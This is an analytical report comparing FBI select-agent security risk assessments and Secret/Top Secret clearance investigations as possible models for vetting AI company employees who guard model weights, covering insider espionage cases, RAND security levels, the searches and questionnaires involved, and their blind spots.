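# FBI Security Risk Assessments and National Security Clearances as Models for Vetting People Who Guard AI Model Weights

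## The two kinds of vetting and the job of guarding model weights

Personnel vetting means checking people before they gain access to something that could do great harm in the wrong hands. Some systems also check them again afterwards. The United States has two established forms of vetting. Anyone who wants to work with the pathogens and toxins known as select agents must pass an FBI security risk assessment (SRA), which searches records for a fixed list of disqualifying facts. Anyone who needs to see classified government information must hold a security clearance, such as Secret or Top Secret. For a clearance, investigators gather facts about the applicant's life, and an official judges the record as a whole.

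AI companies now have a similar problem, because they have to decide which employees to trust with the weights of the most capable AI models. Neither Congress nor any president designed the SRA or the clearance for this workforce, which is private and partly foreign. The question is which of the two is the better pattern for vetting these employees, and what each would miss.

### What a thief gains from the weights

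An AI model's weights are numbers set during training and stored in computer files. Producing them takes vast amounts of data and computing power. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who copies the files can run the model without paying to train it. The thief needs computers to run it on, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

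A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. A stolen copy runs without any of these controls, and the owner cannot recall it. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Model weights attract foreign states for both economic and military reasons. The leading companies describe the technology as a force that could create vast fortunes and dominate future warfare, as Mint noted in October 2026 in a Wall Street Journal article on espionage at the labs. A rival can also put stolen AI code to use quickly, whereas someone who steals a chip design must still find the means to build the hardware, according to Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). His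 point applies more strongly to weights, which are the finished product, though a state would still have to find the chips to run a stolen model on a large scale.

### Planted and recruited insiders

An insider is anyone whose job gives them authorised access, such as an employee, a contractor or a data centre technician. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) recounts trial evidence that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used routine credentials and approved tools to move more than 1,000 files on Google's AI computing infrastructure out of the company's systems, and that he secretly joined and later founded technology companies in China while Google still employed him. A court in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. His files concerned chips and networks, not weights, but labs worry that an insider could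 take weights the same way. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many methods of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

A hostile intelligence service can place an insider in a company by training someone before he applies and helping him become a strong candidate for sensitive roles. RAND calls this candidate placement. It takes more resources than approaching someone already in the job, but it yields reliable and extensive access, and the same preparation works for several targets because many employers select on similar criteria. A service that knows which facts disqualify an applicant will presumably also choose someone to whom none of them apply.

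The service can instead recruit someone who joined honestly, and the approach may look nothing like espionage. In one scenario from OpenAI's staff training, according to Mint, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. The company also warns staff about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and seduction. RAND adds that recruiters can hide who they work for. A recruiter can pose as a champion of openness if the employee thinks the company is too secretive, or propose a scheme that would supposedly slow AI down if the employee fears it is advancing too fast. A state can also use harsher methods, such as threatening an employee's relatives, or coaxing the employee into one small breach and then using it as blackmail. Some insiders, such as Ding, who was building his own business, act without a recruiter.

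Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, named both dangers when it registered to sell shares in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* summarises its warnings that outsiders might take jobs under false identities and that someone might pressure employees to share sensitive data. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, the company wrote that applicants with false identities had already targeted it, but described pressure on staff only as a possibility. Neither statement shows how often a state is behind the attempt. Companies use such filings to list every danger they can foresee, and people have reasons other than espionage for applying under a false name.

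### RAND's five security levels

Companies and officials need a way to specify how much protection is enough. RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), which much of the later discussion uses. Each level is defined by the attacker that a system at that level could probably stop, and each has a benchmark listing the minimum measures such a system would need. Most of the measures are technical. The table lists those that concern people.

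| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Measures concerning people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Regular mandatory training; drills to identify employees who ignore the rules |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | An insider threat programme; a scheme for reporting security risks |
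| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | An advanced insider threat programme; occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information; personal protection for people who handle sensitive material |

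The scale first covers insiders at SL3, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks for a system that has reached only SL2. But the SL3 insider is mainly someone acting alone or for a commercial rival. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service is backed by a state's money, training and patience, so that threat belongs to SL4 or SL5.

At SL5, the benchmark comes close to the clearance system. It refers to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is intelligence material that the government holds under controls beyond those for ordinary Top Secret documents. People who see it need a Top Secret-level investigation. RAND's overview lists this benchmark under standards for securing the weights, not under personnel security, so it applies to the whole installation, and vetting staff would be one part of meeting it. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and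 that a company would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

The benchmarks are based on interviews with about thirty experts and on published evidence about attacks. The experts agreed less about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

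RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Specialists in the study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. The benchmarks for the top two levels include personnel vetting to government standards. Separately, the SL5 Standard turns the highest level into detailed requirements.

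### Where the two systems came from

The SRA grew out of the anthrax letters sent through the US mail in the autumn of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year defined classes of "restricted persons" who may not possess select agents, and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 added more grounds for exclusion and created the assessment. It was meant to keep people who had engaged in criminal or terrorist activities away from dangerous materials, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). The rules cover university and company laboratories as well as government ones. The FBI checks the applicant against the criteria and reports the result, and either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection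 Service makes the final decision. FBI staff have little discretion because Congress fixed the criteria, which range from serious criminal convictions to reasonable suspicion of being a foreign power's agent.

Security clearances rest mainly on presidential orders. Executive Order 10450, which President Eisenhower signed in 1953, required federal agencies to investigate their civilian employees. President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 of 1995 set common rules across the executive branch for access to classified information. A clearance protects information whose disclosure could damage national security. That damage could be serious for Secret information and exceptionally grave for Top Secret information. A federal agency decides whether to grant access, even when the applicant works for a private contractor. It must find that access is clearly consistent with national security, and it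 resolves doubts against the applicant.

Model weights resemble what each system guards. They are information, which a spy can copy without anyone missing the original, and the clearance system exists to stop that kind of loss. But they are also a capability that someone bent on harm could readily use, like a vial of anthrax, and the people who work with them are mostly scientists and engineers in private organisations, like many SRA applicants. Many are also foreign. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent.

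The companies' weights are private property. Working with them does not by itself require an SRA or a clearance, and the government's role in vetting employees who do is still unsettled. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their most advanced models. The help it lists includes "assisting with personnel vetting," according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. In the original version of that article, also titled *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that vetting in proportion to risk would let American labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security.

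### Four tasks for vetting

A vetting system has four jobs in countering espionage. It helps to consider them separately because a system can be good at one and useless at another.

1. Exclude people already known to be a risk. Some official file already holds the damaging fact, such as a conviction, a warrant or an entry in a counterintelligence database. The work consists of reaching the right files and making sure that the applicant is who he claims to be.

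2. Uncover foreign ties that the person has not disclosed. The tie may be a second employer, a payment or a contact in a foreign government. Ding's Chinese companies were of this sort. Government databases may hold no trace of it, so someone has to question the applicant, talk to people who know him and compare the accounts. Even then, an employee whose recruiter posed as a journalist or an activist cannot disclose a tie to a state that he does not know he has.

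3. Judge how open the person is to pressure or recruitment. Here there may be no misconduct to find. The assessor has to forecast behaviour from circumstances such as debts, grievances, or relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. Most people in those circumstances never betray anyone, which makes this the task with the greatest room for error and for unfairness.

4. Notice change after access is granted. Ding joined Google in 2019, and the uploads began in May 2022. A check at hiring, however thorough, would have come about three years too early. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks and who therefore has an interest in the matter, made the general point to the Wall Street Journal: companies tend to verify a person's identity and then trust what the person does, and so they can miss a threat that develops over time.

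A company screens for a planted spy mainly by searching records and uncovering hidden ties, because the spy already has a foreign allegiance when he applies. An employee who turns later may have had a clean record and no foreign contact when he was hired. To guard against him, the company depends on having judged his vulnerability well and on somebody noticing when his conduct or circumstances change.

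### Vetting beside technical limits on access

No check on people will catch every spy, so companies also limit what any one employee can do. RAND's benchmark for SL3 requires that authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and that more than one person approve sensitive actions. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. Limiting what employees can do also protects against mistakes by honest employees, which are a large part of insider risk and which no investigation of loyalty would reduce.

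Algorithmic insights are harder to protect because people can pass them on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore put the most emphasis on compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At OpenAI, however, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to people familiar with its practices cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders and nation-states. It has recently reassigned production engineers to security. In October 2026, federal agents arrested one of its engineers over a hidden recording device. Constantin writes that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and that Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community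 to watch for risks among its own employees.

Technical limits also determine how many people a company must vet. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A company could have investigators spend weeks on each of thirty people, but if thousands of employees keep their access, it will be strongly tempted to use something as quick as a records search.

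## How the FBI carries out a security risk assessment

The SRA is a fairly quick search, and nobody interviews the applicant or judges his character. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* calls it an "electronic records check". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run that programme, which regulates select agents.

### From the laboratory to the FBI

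Under the main statute, *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* in the U.S. Code, the laboratory first decides who has a legitimate need to handle the agents. It may give access only to those people, and it must then submit their names to the government.

According to *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, a regulation in the online eCFR, people have access if they possess a select agent or are able to gain possession of one. This definition covers more than scientists. The roles for which a laboratory can request approval include IT, janitorial and shipping staff, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. A cleaner without approval may enter a room where select agents are within reach only if an approved person escorts him throughout. Without an escort, the laboratory has to add locks or move the agents. Under a neighbouring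 section of the eCFR, the FBI also assesses anyone who owns at least half of a private company or manages its work with select agents.

Each laboratory has a Responsible Official, who answers to the regulators for the laboratory's compliance. The official starts the application by sending the applicant's details to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which issues an identifying number. The applicant then completes form FD-961 and gives two sets of fingerprints at a local police office. After the official reviews and signs the form, the laboratory sends the whole package to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) in West Virginia. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* lists the steps in this order.

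The FBI (2023) estimates that the five-page form takes an hour and a half. Applicants give their names, Social Security number, email addresses, current and renounced citizenships, and every state in which they have lived since age 18. They attach a photograph and answer nine questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure", one for each ground that automatically disqualifies a person. A knowingly false answer is a felony that carries up to five years in prison. The Responsible Official must discuss any problem in the answers with the applicant before the form goes to the FBI. Someone with a disqualifying conviction therefore has to admit it to his employer, lie to both his employer and the FBI, or not apply.

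The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found in 2005 that BRAG usually finished an assessment within 45 days and that a permanent staff of nine could complete about 500 a month. Collecting everything for one applicant could take up to six months, because many state and local courts kept their records on paper and some mental institutions were reluctant to share information. A laboratory can ask for a faster decision if it shows good cause, such as a public health emergency or a short visit by a prominent researcher.

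The first round, in 2003, went badly, and it is a warning for anyone who plans to vet a workforce that already has access. Before the new law, fewer than half of the country's laboratories, and fewer than 20 percent of state and university laboratories, had run background checks on employees who worked with select agents. BRAG received 9,720 applications by the November deadline, but 41 percent had missing information or unusable fingerprints. Pending cases peaked at 5,809 in August. To keep important laboratories open, the regulators let people with complete applications work provisionally while they waited. BRAG cleared the backlog by June 2004.

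### What the analysts search

One analyst handles each case and searches about eighteen sources, listed in the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). The table gives the main ones.

| Source | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Next Generation Identification, the FBI's fingerprint system | Criminal and civil records that match the applicant's fingerprints |
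| Defense Department and Homeland Security biometric systems | Military information; immigration history; links to terrorism |
| National Crime Information Center | Warrants; presence on the no-fly list; terrorism information |
| Interstate Identification Index | Criminal history across the states |
| National Data Exchange | Police reports, including complaints, welfare checks and traffic incidents |
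| Firearms denial file | Restrictions on the person's right to own a gun |
| Veterans Affairs and Defense Department files | Mental health records |
| Canadian police and court records | Criminal history in Canada |
| Accurint, a commercial database | Biographical details; criminal information |
| Classified FBI databases | Terrorism information; criminal matters; federal investigations still under way |

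Analysts also use court websites to learn how a criminal case ended, and the legal database Westlaw to look up the statute. They need both because an offence counts only if the law allows a sentence of more than a year.

A private employer can buy some of this information, but it cannot search the classified FBI files that would contain any suspicion of espionage. The search's other strength is its use of fingerprints. Anthropic has reported applicants with false identities, and a fingerprint search would expose such an applicant if the government already held their prints under another name.

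The search is weaker for someone who has lived mostly abroad. A foreign conviction disqualifies an applicant just as an American one does, but Canada is the only foreign country whose police and court records appear on the FBI's list. For a researcher who arrived from any other country two years ago, the analyst may have little more than an immigration file and the applicant's own answers. Mental health information is also limited, because the FBI lists medical files only for veterans and military personnel. For other applicants, it presumably relies on their answers and any mention in court or police files.

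### What the FBI does not look into

The 2005 inspection compared the SRA with the investigation then required for Top Secret access. For the clearance, investigators interviewed the applicant, his spouse and his references, obtained a credit report, asked local police about him, and confirmed where he had studied, worked and lived. The SRA included none of these steps. FD-961 does not ask about employment history, debts, income, foreign relatives, foreign contacts or travel, so the analyst has no statements on these subjects to check.

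The law, more than the applicant's privacy, keeps the search this narrow. By signing the form, applicants allow the Justice Department to collect financial information and question people who know them. But under the U.S. Code, the government searches electronic databases "for the sole purpose" of finding out whether the person falls into one of the listed categories. No category covers police complaints that never led to a charge, even if an analyst finds several.

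The SRA is more than a smaller version of a clearance investigation. In 2003 a senior Defense Department official asked the FBI to exempt 400 people who already had clearances, arguing that the SRA would repeat work already done. The FBI refused because the law allowed no such exemption. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General looked into the matter and found that the SRA also covered files that clearance investigators did not routinely search, including classified FBI indices, a terrorist tracking database and visa records. Clearance investigations have changed since 2005, so this list may be out of date. The finding is still a reason to check which databases each process covers before letting one replace the other.

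### The grounds for refusal

A "restricted person" who possesses select agents can go to prison for up to ten years. Under the U.S. Code, the term covers anyone who:

- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- has a conviction for such a crime;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- uses controlled drugs unlawfully;
- is in the United States unlawfully;
- has a formal finding of mental incapacity or dangerousness against him, or a compulsory commitment to a mental institution;
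- is a national of a state that sponsors terrorism and has no permanent residence in the United States, or acts for the government of such a state;
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
- belongs to a terrorist organisation or acts for one.

Most of these grounds have little to do with espionage and resemble the rules on who may buy a gun. A conviction counts even if the judge gave only probation, unless a court later expunges it. Marijuana use within the past year disqualifies an applicant even in a state that permits it. An AI company in California that copied the marijuana rule would lose engineers over conduct that is legal there, with no obvious gain against foreign intelligence services.

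The FBI must also tell the regulators if any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the applicant of committing a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organisation, or of being an agent of a foreign power.

### Suspected agents and foreign nationals

The ground concerning agents of a foreign power is the SRA's main protection against spies. It applies to people of any nationality, whichever country they serve, and doesn't require a charge or conviction. But BRAG's analysts only check whether someone else has already recorded a suspicion that the applicant is an agent; they don't investigate the question themselves. The FBI's list of sources doesn't name any CIA or National Security Agency database, so the analysts presumably learn of a suspicion held by either agency only if that agency has shared it. An employee recruited by a foreign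 service would pass if the recruitment had not attracted official attention.

The nationality bar applies only to nationals of countries on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism. The department removed Syria from the list on 24 August 2026 (Jackson and Pitas, 2026, *US removes Syria's designation as State Sponsor of Terrorism list*), leaving Iran, Cuba and North Korea (Watkins, 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list after 47 years*). China and Russia are not on the list, so a Chinese or Russian citizen with a valid work visa can pass an SRA. An Iranian with a green card can also pass, because the bar exempts permanent residents.

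Syria's removal also shows that the bar follows foreign policy. According to the law firm Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026), the State Department acted under two statutes to which the definition of a restricted person refers. A Syrian scientist on a visa whom the law excluded on 23 August presumably became eligible the next day, though nothing about him had changed. A nationality rule aimed at technological rivals would have to start from a different list. One example is the list of seven countries, including China, to which the United States refuses arms exports as a matter of policy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from arms export ban* (2026). Whether a nationality rule would be wise or lawful for AI companies is a separate question.

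Foreign applicants must be physically in the United States, with a valid visa or permanent residence, before they apply. A work permit alone is not enough, because it does not confer immigration status. If a laboratory sends the form before a new recruit has entered the country, the immigration search finds no record of lawful entry, and BRAG classes the recruit as a restricted person.

### Who decides, and how to appeal

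After BRAG reports its result, the regulator's discretion depends on the ground for denying access. Under the eCFR, the regulator must refuse or revoke access if the applicant is a restricted person. It cannot consider how long ago a crime took place or how valuable the research is.

The regulator "may" deny, limit or revoke access on any of the three grounds of suspicion, which include suspected work for a foreign power, after consulting the Attorney General. In 2005 the Justice Department's inspectors wrote that the FBI had to class people under suspicion as restricted persons too, but the present regulation treats them separately. The regulation also lets the regulator take these steps whenever necessary to protect public health and safety, even if no listed ground applies.

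Oddly, this means the regulator must refuse someone who acts for the government of Iran, because he is a restricted person, but can choose whether to refuse someone whom federal agents reasonably suspect of spying for China. There could be good reasons for this discretion. Reasonable suspicion is a low standard and may turn out to be wrong, and a refusal might warn a suspect whom the FBI is still watching. But an AI company that adopted the same structure would need to decide who makes that choice and what happens to the person's access in the meantime.

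Anyone who is denied access or loses it has 180 days to appeal in writing and must state the facts that support the appeal. A restricted person remains restricted during the appeal. For agents that affect human health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services makes the government's final decision, although the person can still go to court.

A person who appeals may never see the evidence against him. The Secretary may consider material in private if disclosing it could compromise national security or a criminal investigation. A court may do the same, and if it decides that the person should be able to respond, it must let the government delete sensitive details or provide a summary. Someone with an old conviction can contest a court record, but an applicant suspected of being a foreign agent may have to answer an accusation without knowing its source or details.

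By January 2005, 20 of the first 72 people BRAG restricted had appealed, and six had won. Appellants generally bore the burden of proof. A person with a conviction could win by persuading the state to expunge it, so a successful appeal did not always mean that BRAG had made a mistake.

### Five hundred restrictions

From the start of the programme in 2003 to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about 0.56 percent. By December 2004, BRAG had restricted a similar share, 72 people out of 12,982 completed cases. Those cases included 1,080 requests that applicants or laboratories had withdrawn.

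The share of assessments that led to a restriction, 0.56 percent, does not show how well the SRA works. That would require the detection rate, which is the share of dangerous applicants whom the check stops, and nobody knows how many dangerous people applied. Suppose that ten foreign agents had applied since 2003. Whether the FBI had stopped one of them (a detection rate of 10 percent) or all ten (100 percent), the share of restrictions among all assessments could still be about 0.56 percent.

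The total of 88,536 counts assessments rather than people. Approval lasts at most three years, so a scientist who works with select agents for nine years needs at least three assessments, and the FBI presumably counts each one. Only 10,736 people at 264 institutions were under active monitoring in July 2024. Counting each person once would probably raise the share of restrictions.

The figures don't include people who never apply because the rules deter them. The form lists the disqualifying questions, and the employer sees the answers first, so many people with a felony conviction probably do not apply. The SRA may well exclude more of them this way than through its searches, but the questions give a trained spy with a clean record no such reason to stay away.

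The 500 may also include people who pose no danger. Some may be researchers whose laboratories sent the form before they had entered the country, and the FBI does not state whether the number includes people who later won an appeal.

The 2005 inspection listed the grounds for restricting the first 72 people. More than 50 had felony convictions, seven were in the country unlawfully, four were fugitives and one was a suspected agent of a foreign power. The FBI's 2024 figures do not include the grounds for restriction.

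## How investigators gather information for a Secret or Top Secret clearance

An investigator working on a clearance starts with the applicant's own account of his life, whereas an SRA analyst looks for records that match a list. The investigator checks the account against records and, for Top Secret, against what other people say about the applicant.

### From job offer to first access

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a contractor already cleared for classified work, must offer them a job that requires one, and an agency must sponsor them. An AI company with no classified work cannot put its researchers through the process just because they handle valuable weights.

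*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), sets out the steps. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), and gives fingerprints if the job requires them. The sponsoring agency reads the form and runs quick checks on identity, citizenship and credit, and in federal financial and law enforcement databases. An investigator then verifies the answers, collects more records and holds the interviews required for the level of clearance. The file goes to an adjudicator, who decides whether to grant the clearance. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of the government's background investigations.

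Many people start work before their investigation is complete. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management set the rules for vetting. Their *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* allow an agency to let a person begin work, and even to grant temporary access to classified information, once the most informative record checks are done. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that about 80 percent of the workers the government vets do not have to wait for a final decision. The estimate is based on incomplete data and includes many workers without clearances.

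This order of events helps a planted spy with a clean record, who will pass the early checks and may have been at work for weeks before an investigator interviews anyone. A company that copied the clearance system would have to decide whether new employees could access the weights in the meantime.

### Foreign ties on the SF-86

Applicants for Secret and Top Secret clearances fill in the same form, the SF-86. OPM's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016), as the form is officially titled, gives an estimated completion time of 150 minutes, an hour more than the SRA form. That looks too low for anyone with an international career. In its guide to the form, DCSA tells applicants to list every home and job of the past ten years, without gaps, and every school they attended in that period.

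Several sections concern foreign ties:

- Applicants list parents, siblings, children and in-laws, including those they have never met. For living relatives who are not US citizens, they give the employer, how often they are in touch, and any link to a foreign government, military or intelligence service.
- They list other foreign nationals with whom they have had "close and/or continuing contact" in the past seven years, if affection, influence, common interests or obligation binds them or their partner to that person.
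- They disclose any foreign property, bank account or investment that they, their partner or their dependent children have ever owned, including anything that someone else controlled for them. They must also say whether they have ever supported a foreign national financially.
- For the past seven years, they report business ventures with foreign nationals, job offers from them, advice to foreign organisations, contact with foreign governments, and conferences abroad.
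- They list every private trip abroad in the past seven years. For each one, they say whether anyone showed undue interest in their job, or pressed them to cooperate with a foreign government.

According to a legal reading in ClearanceJobs (2018), a news site for people with clearances, the question about foreign contacts does not require applicants to report fleeting contacts or arm's-length business. An employee who had met a recruiter twice would probably not have to report him. A job offer from him would be reportable, but only if the employee knew he was foreign. The employee in OpenAI's playground scenario could answer every question on the SF-86 truthfully without mentioning the stranger.

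An AI researcher who studied abroad, keeps in touch with old classmates and travels to conferences would fill many pages with innocent entries, and someone has to read them and decide which to investigate. Any one of these ties is weaker evidence of risk in a workforce where they are common.

### Secret and Top Secret compared

The government uses a Tier 3 investigation for a Secret clearance and a Tier 5 investigation for Top Secret. Outsiders cannot easily check the exact requirements because a federal judge rejected a suit to release the 2012 standards that define them, according to Courthouse News' *FOIA*. But the main differences are clear from government disclosures and from the older investigations that these two replaced. Tier 3 replaced two investigations that relied on record checks, one of them supplemented by written enquiries, according to *Tier 3 Implementation of Federal Investigative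 Standards*. Tier 5 follows the older Top Secret pattern, in which investigators also interviewed people in person.

| | SRA | Tier 3 investigation (Secret) | Tier 5 investigation (Top Secret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's account of foreign ties | Citizenships and the listed grounds | Full SF-86 | Full SF-86 |
| National criminal records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enquiries to local police | No | Yes | Yes |
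| Credit report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interview with the applicant | No | If something needs explaining | Routine |
| Employers | No enquiries | Mostly written enquiries | Records and interviews |
| References and neighbours | No enquiries | No routine interviews | Interviews |
| Former spouses | No enquiries | No routine interviews | Interviews, mainly after recent divorces |
| What triggers extra work | A record that may match a listed ground | A discrepancy, an omission or a possible problem | The same, and investigators already have more people to ask |

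Someone with a record that raises no concerns can therefore obtain a Secret clearance without meeting an investigator. The Tier 3 investigation's methods are closer to those of the SRA than to those of the Tier 5 investigation, although the SF-86 and the credit report give investigators much more information. A company that promised vetting "equivalent to a security clearance" would need to say whether it meant Secret or Top Secret.

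An unpaid debt, an arrest that the applicant left out or a gap between jobs can lead to an interview, even at the Secret level. The investigator may ask about any answer on the form and request supporting documents, such as naturalisation papers or court records. The investigator can also look further back than the form does to resolve a problem. According to the form, the government may search federal records on the applicant's partner and immediate family too.

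Neither investigation normally includes a polygraph. Some agencies add one, and the CIA and the National Security Agency normally require one to join. A counterintelligence polygraph covers subjects such as espionage, sabotage and secret foreign contacts, while a broader version also covers crime and drug use. Most people with a Secret clearance never take either. The error rates of polygraphs are a serious objection to using them.

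Between April and June 2026, DCSA's investigations took an average of 57 days at the Secret level and 82 days at the Top Secret level, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). These averages don't include the time the adjudicator takes to decide. They also need some caution, because Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported significant problems with the reliability of clearance data in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025).

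### From five tiers to three

The 2012 standards created five tiers of investigation. According to the Department of Energy's glossary entry *Investigation*, the lower tiers cover jobs such as low-risk posts and moderate-risk positions of public trust, which need no clearance. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, will replace the five tiers with three, for low, moderate and high risk. Secret clearances fall into the moderate tier and Top Secret clearances into the high tier.

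In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards. The Performance Accountability Council counted two agencies as having switched by the end of June, and the rest have until September 2027 to switch. DCSA handles nearly all the cases, and the council does not name it among the agencies that have switched, so most applicants in late 2026 presumably still go through a Tier 3 or Tier 5 investigation.

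The SF-86's successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ), is at a similar stage. The White House budget office approved it in November 2023 (Federal News Network, *Goodbye SF-86?*, 2024). It has four parts and combines the SF-86 with the questionnaires for less sensitive jobs, according to ClearanceJobs. The Performance Accountability Council reported that the government collected the first completed PVQs between January and March 2026, and just over 300 in the next three months. DCSA began with people who were updating an earlier form. The council wants the PVQ in use for all vetting by September 2027, so a new applicant should still expect the SF-86.

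### What an investigation can miss

Investigators can check what an applicant has written much more easily than they can discover what he has left out. If Google had asked Linwei Ding the SF-86 questions after he founded his company in China, he would have had to disclose it or lie. If he had lied, an American credit report would probably not have revealed the company. An investigator would have needed a colleague, friend or former spouse who knew about it and was willing to say so.

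As on the SRA form, a knowingly false answer is a felony, and agencies generally refuse a clearance to anyone who has deliberately falsified something important. These penalties give an applicant good reason to disclose a minor embarrassment, but they will hardly deter a trained spy, who already faces far worse charges if caught.

Honest applicants also leave things out. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, found that many applicants struggle with the questionnaire and the interviews, and that unclear guidance leads to mistrust. They expect applicants to share more if the process is easier to understand and seems fairer. This matters for an AI company with many foreign employees. A researcher who suspects he will lose his job because his parents live in Shanghai has a reason to play down how often he calls them, and an intelligence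 recruiter may later use that small lie against him.

Foreign records are a harder problem that better forms and friendlier interviewers cannot solve. American investigators have no power to make a foreign university, bank or police force answer them. In a hostile country, an enquiry could also reveal to the intelligence service which of its citizens is about to receive sensitive access. Even if investigators get an answer, a state that planted the applicant may have written the record itself.

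A researcher who moved from Beijing to California four years ago must account for ten years of his life on the SF-86. For the last four, an investigator can talk to neighbours, read police records and visit employers. For the other six, the investigator may have little more than a diploma, the applicant's own statements, and the memories of former classmates who have also moved to the United States. The file can contain no false answers or alarming records and still leave those six years without independent confirmation.

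Executive Order 12968 allows non-citizens limited access to classified information in special cases, but only if investigators can properly examine the previous ten years of the person's life. An AI company that applied this rule strictly would exclude many recent arrivals, regardless of their loyalty. If it ignored the rule, it would be calling its check a Top Secret investigation when the check was much less thorough.

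References have a different weakness, which is that the applicant picks them. He names three people who know him socially and whose combined knowledge of him covers the past seven years. DCSA asks him to choose people "preferably in the U.S." and to leave out relatives and most colleagues. He also names someone, such as a landlord or neighbour, who can confirm each address from the past three years. Applicants rarely name people who dislike them. If the references are poorly chosen, the file fills with warm, vague praise from people who saw only one side of the applicant. A foreign intelligence service could also supply the references for a spy who applies.

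Investigators counter this by finding people whom the applicant did not name. The rules for the older Top Secret investigation called for four social references, at least two of them found by the investigators. Former spouses are also useful because they know a lot about the applicant and have no need to flatter, though some bear grudges. These interviews are slow, and ClearanceJobs (2009) described a proposed government standard that would have dropped interviews with neighbours, former spouses and social references from Top Secret investigations, while keeping those with the applicant and recent supervisors. The 2012 standards superseded that plan.

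### The USIS case

All of this assumes that investigators do the work. In 2014, US Investigations Services (USIS) was the private company that did the most background investigations for OPM. That January, the Justice Department filed a civil complaint accusing USIS of telling OPM that cases were complete when its staff had not carried out the quality reviews its contract required. The department alleged that this happened in at least 665,000 cases between 2008 and 2012, about 40 percent of the company's cases in that period. USIS employees called the practice "dumping". A former manager had exposed it by suing under a law that lets private citizens act against fraud on the government.

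In 2015 the company's parent gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the claims, without a finding of liability. The number of cases does not show how many people received a clearance that a proper review would have prevented. Many of the unreviewed files may have been sound, but adjudicators could not tell which ones were flawed, because an unreviewed file looks much like a reviewed one.

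The Justice Department described the motive as money. USIS was paid for delivering finished cases, and managers pushed files out to meet revenue targets. An AI company that pays a background-check firm for each report would create the same temptation. It could reduce the risk by having someone else re-examine a sample of cases and call the people the investigator claims to have interviewed.

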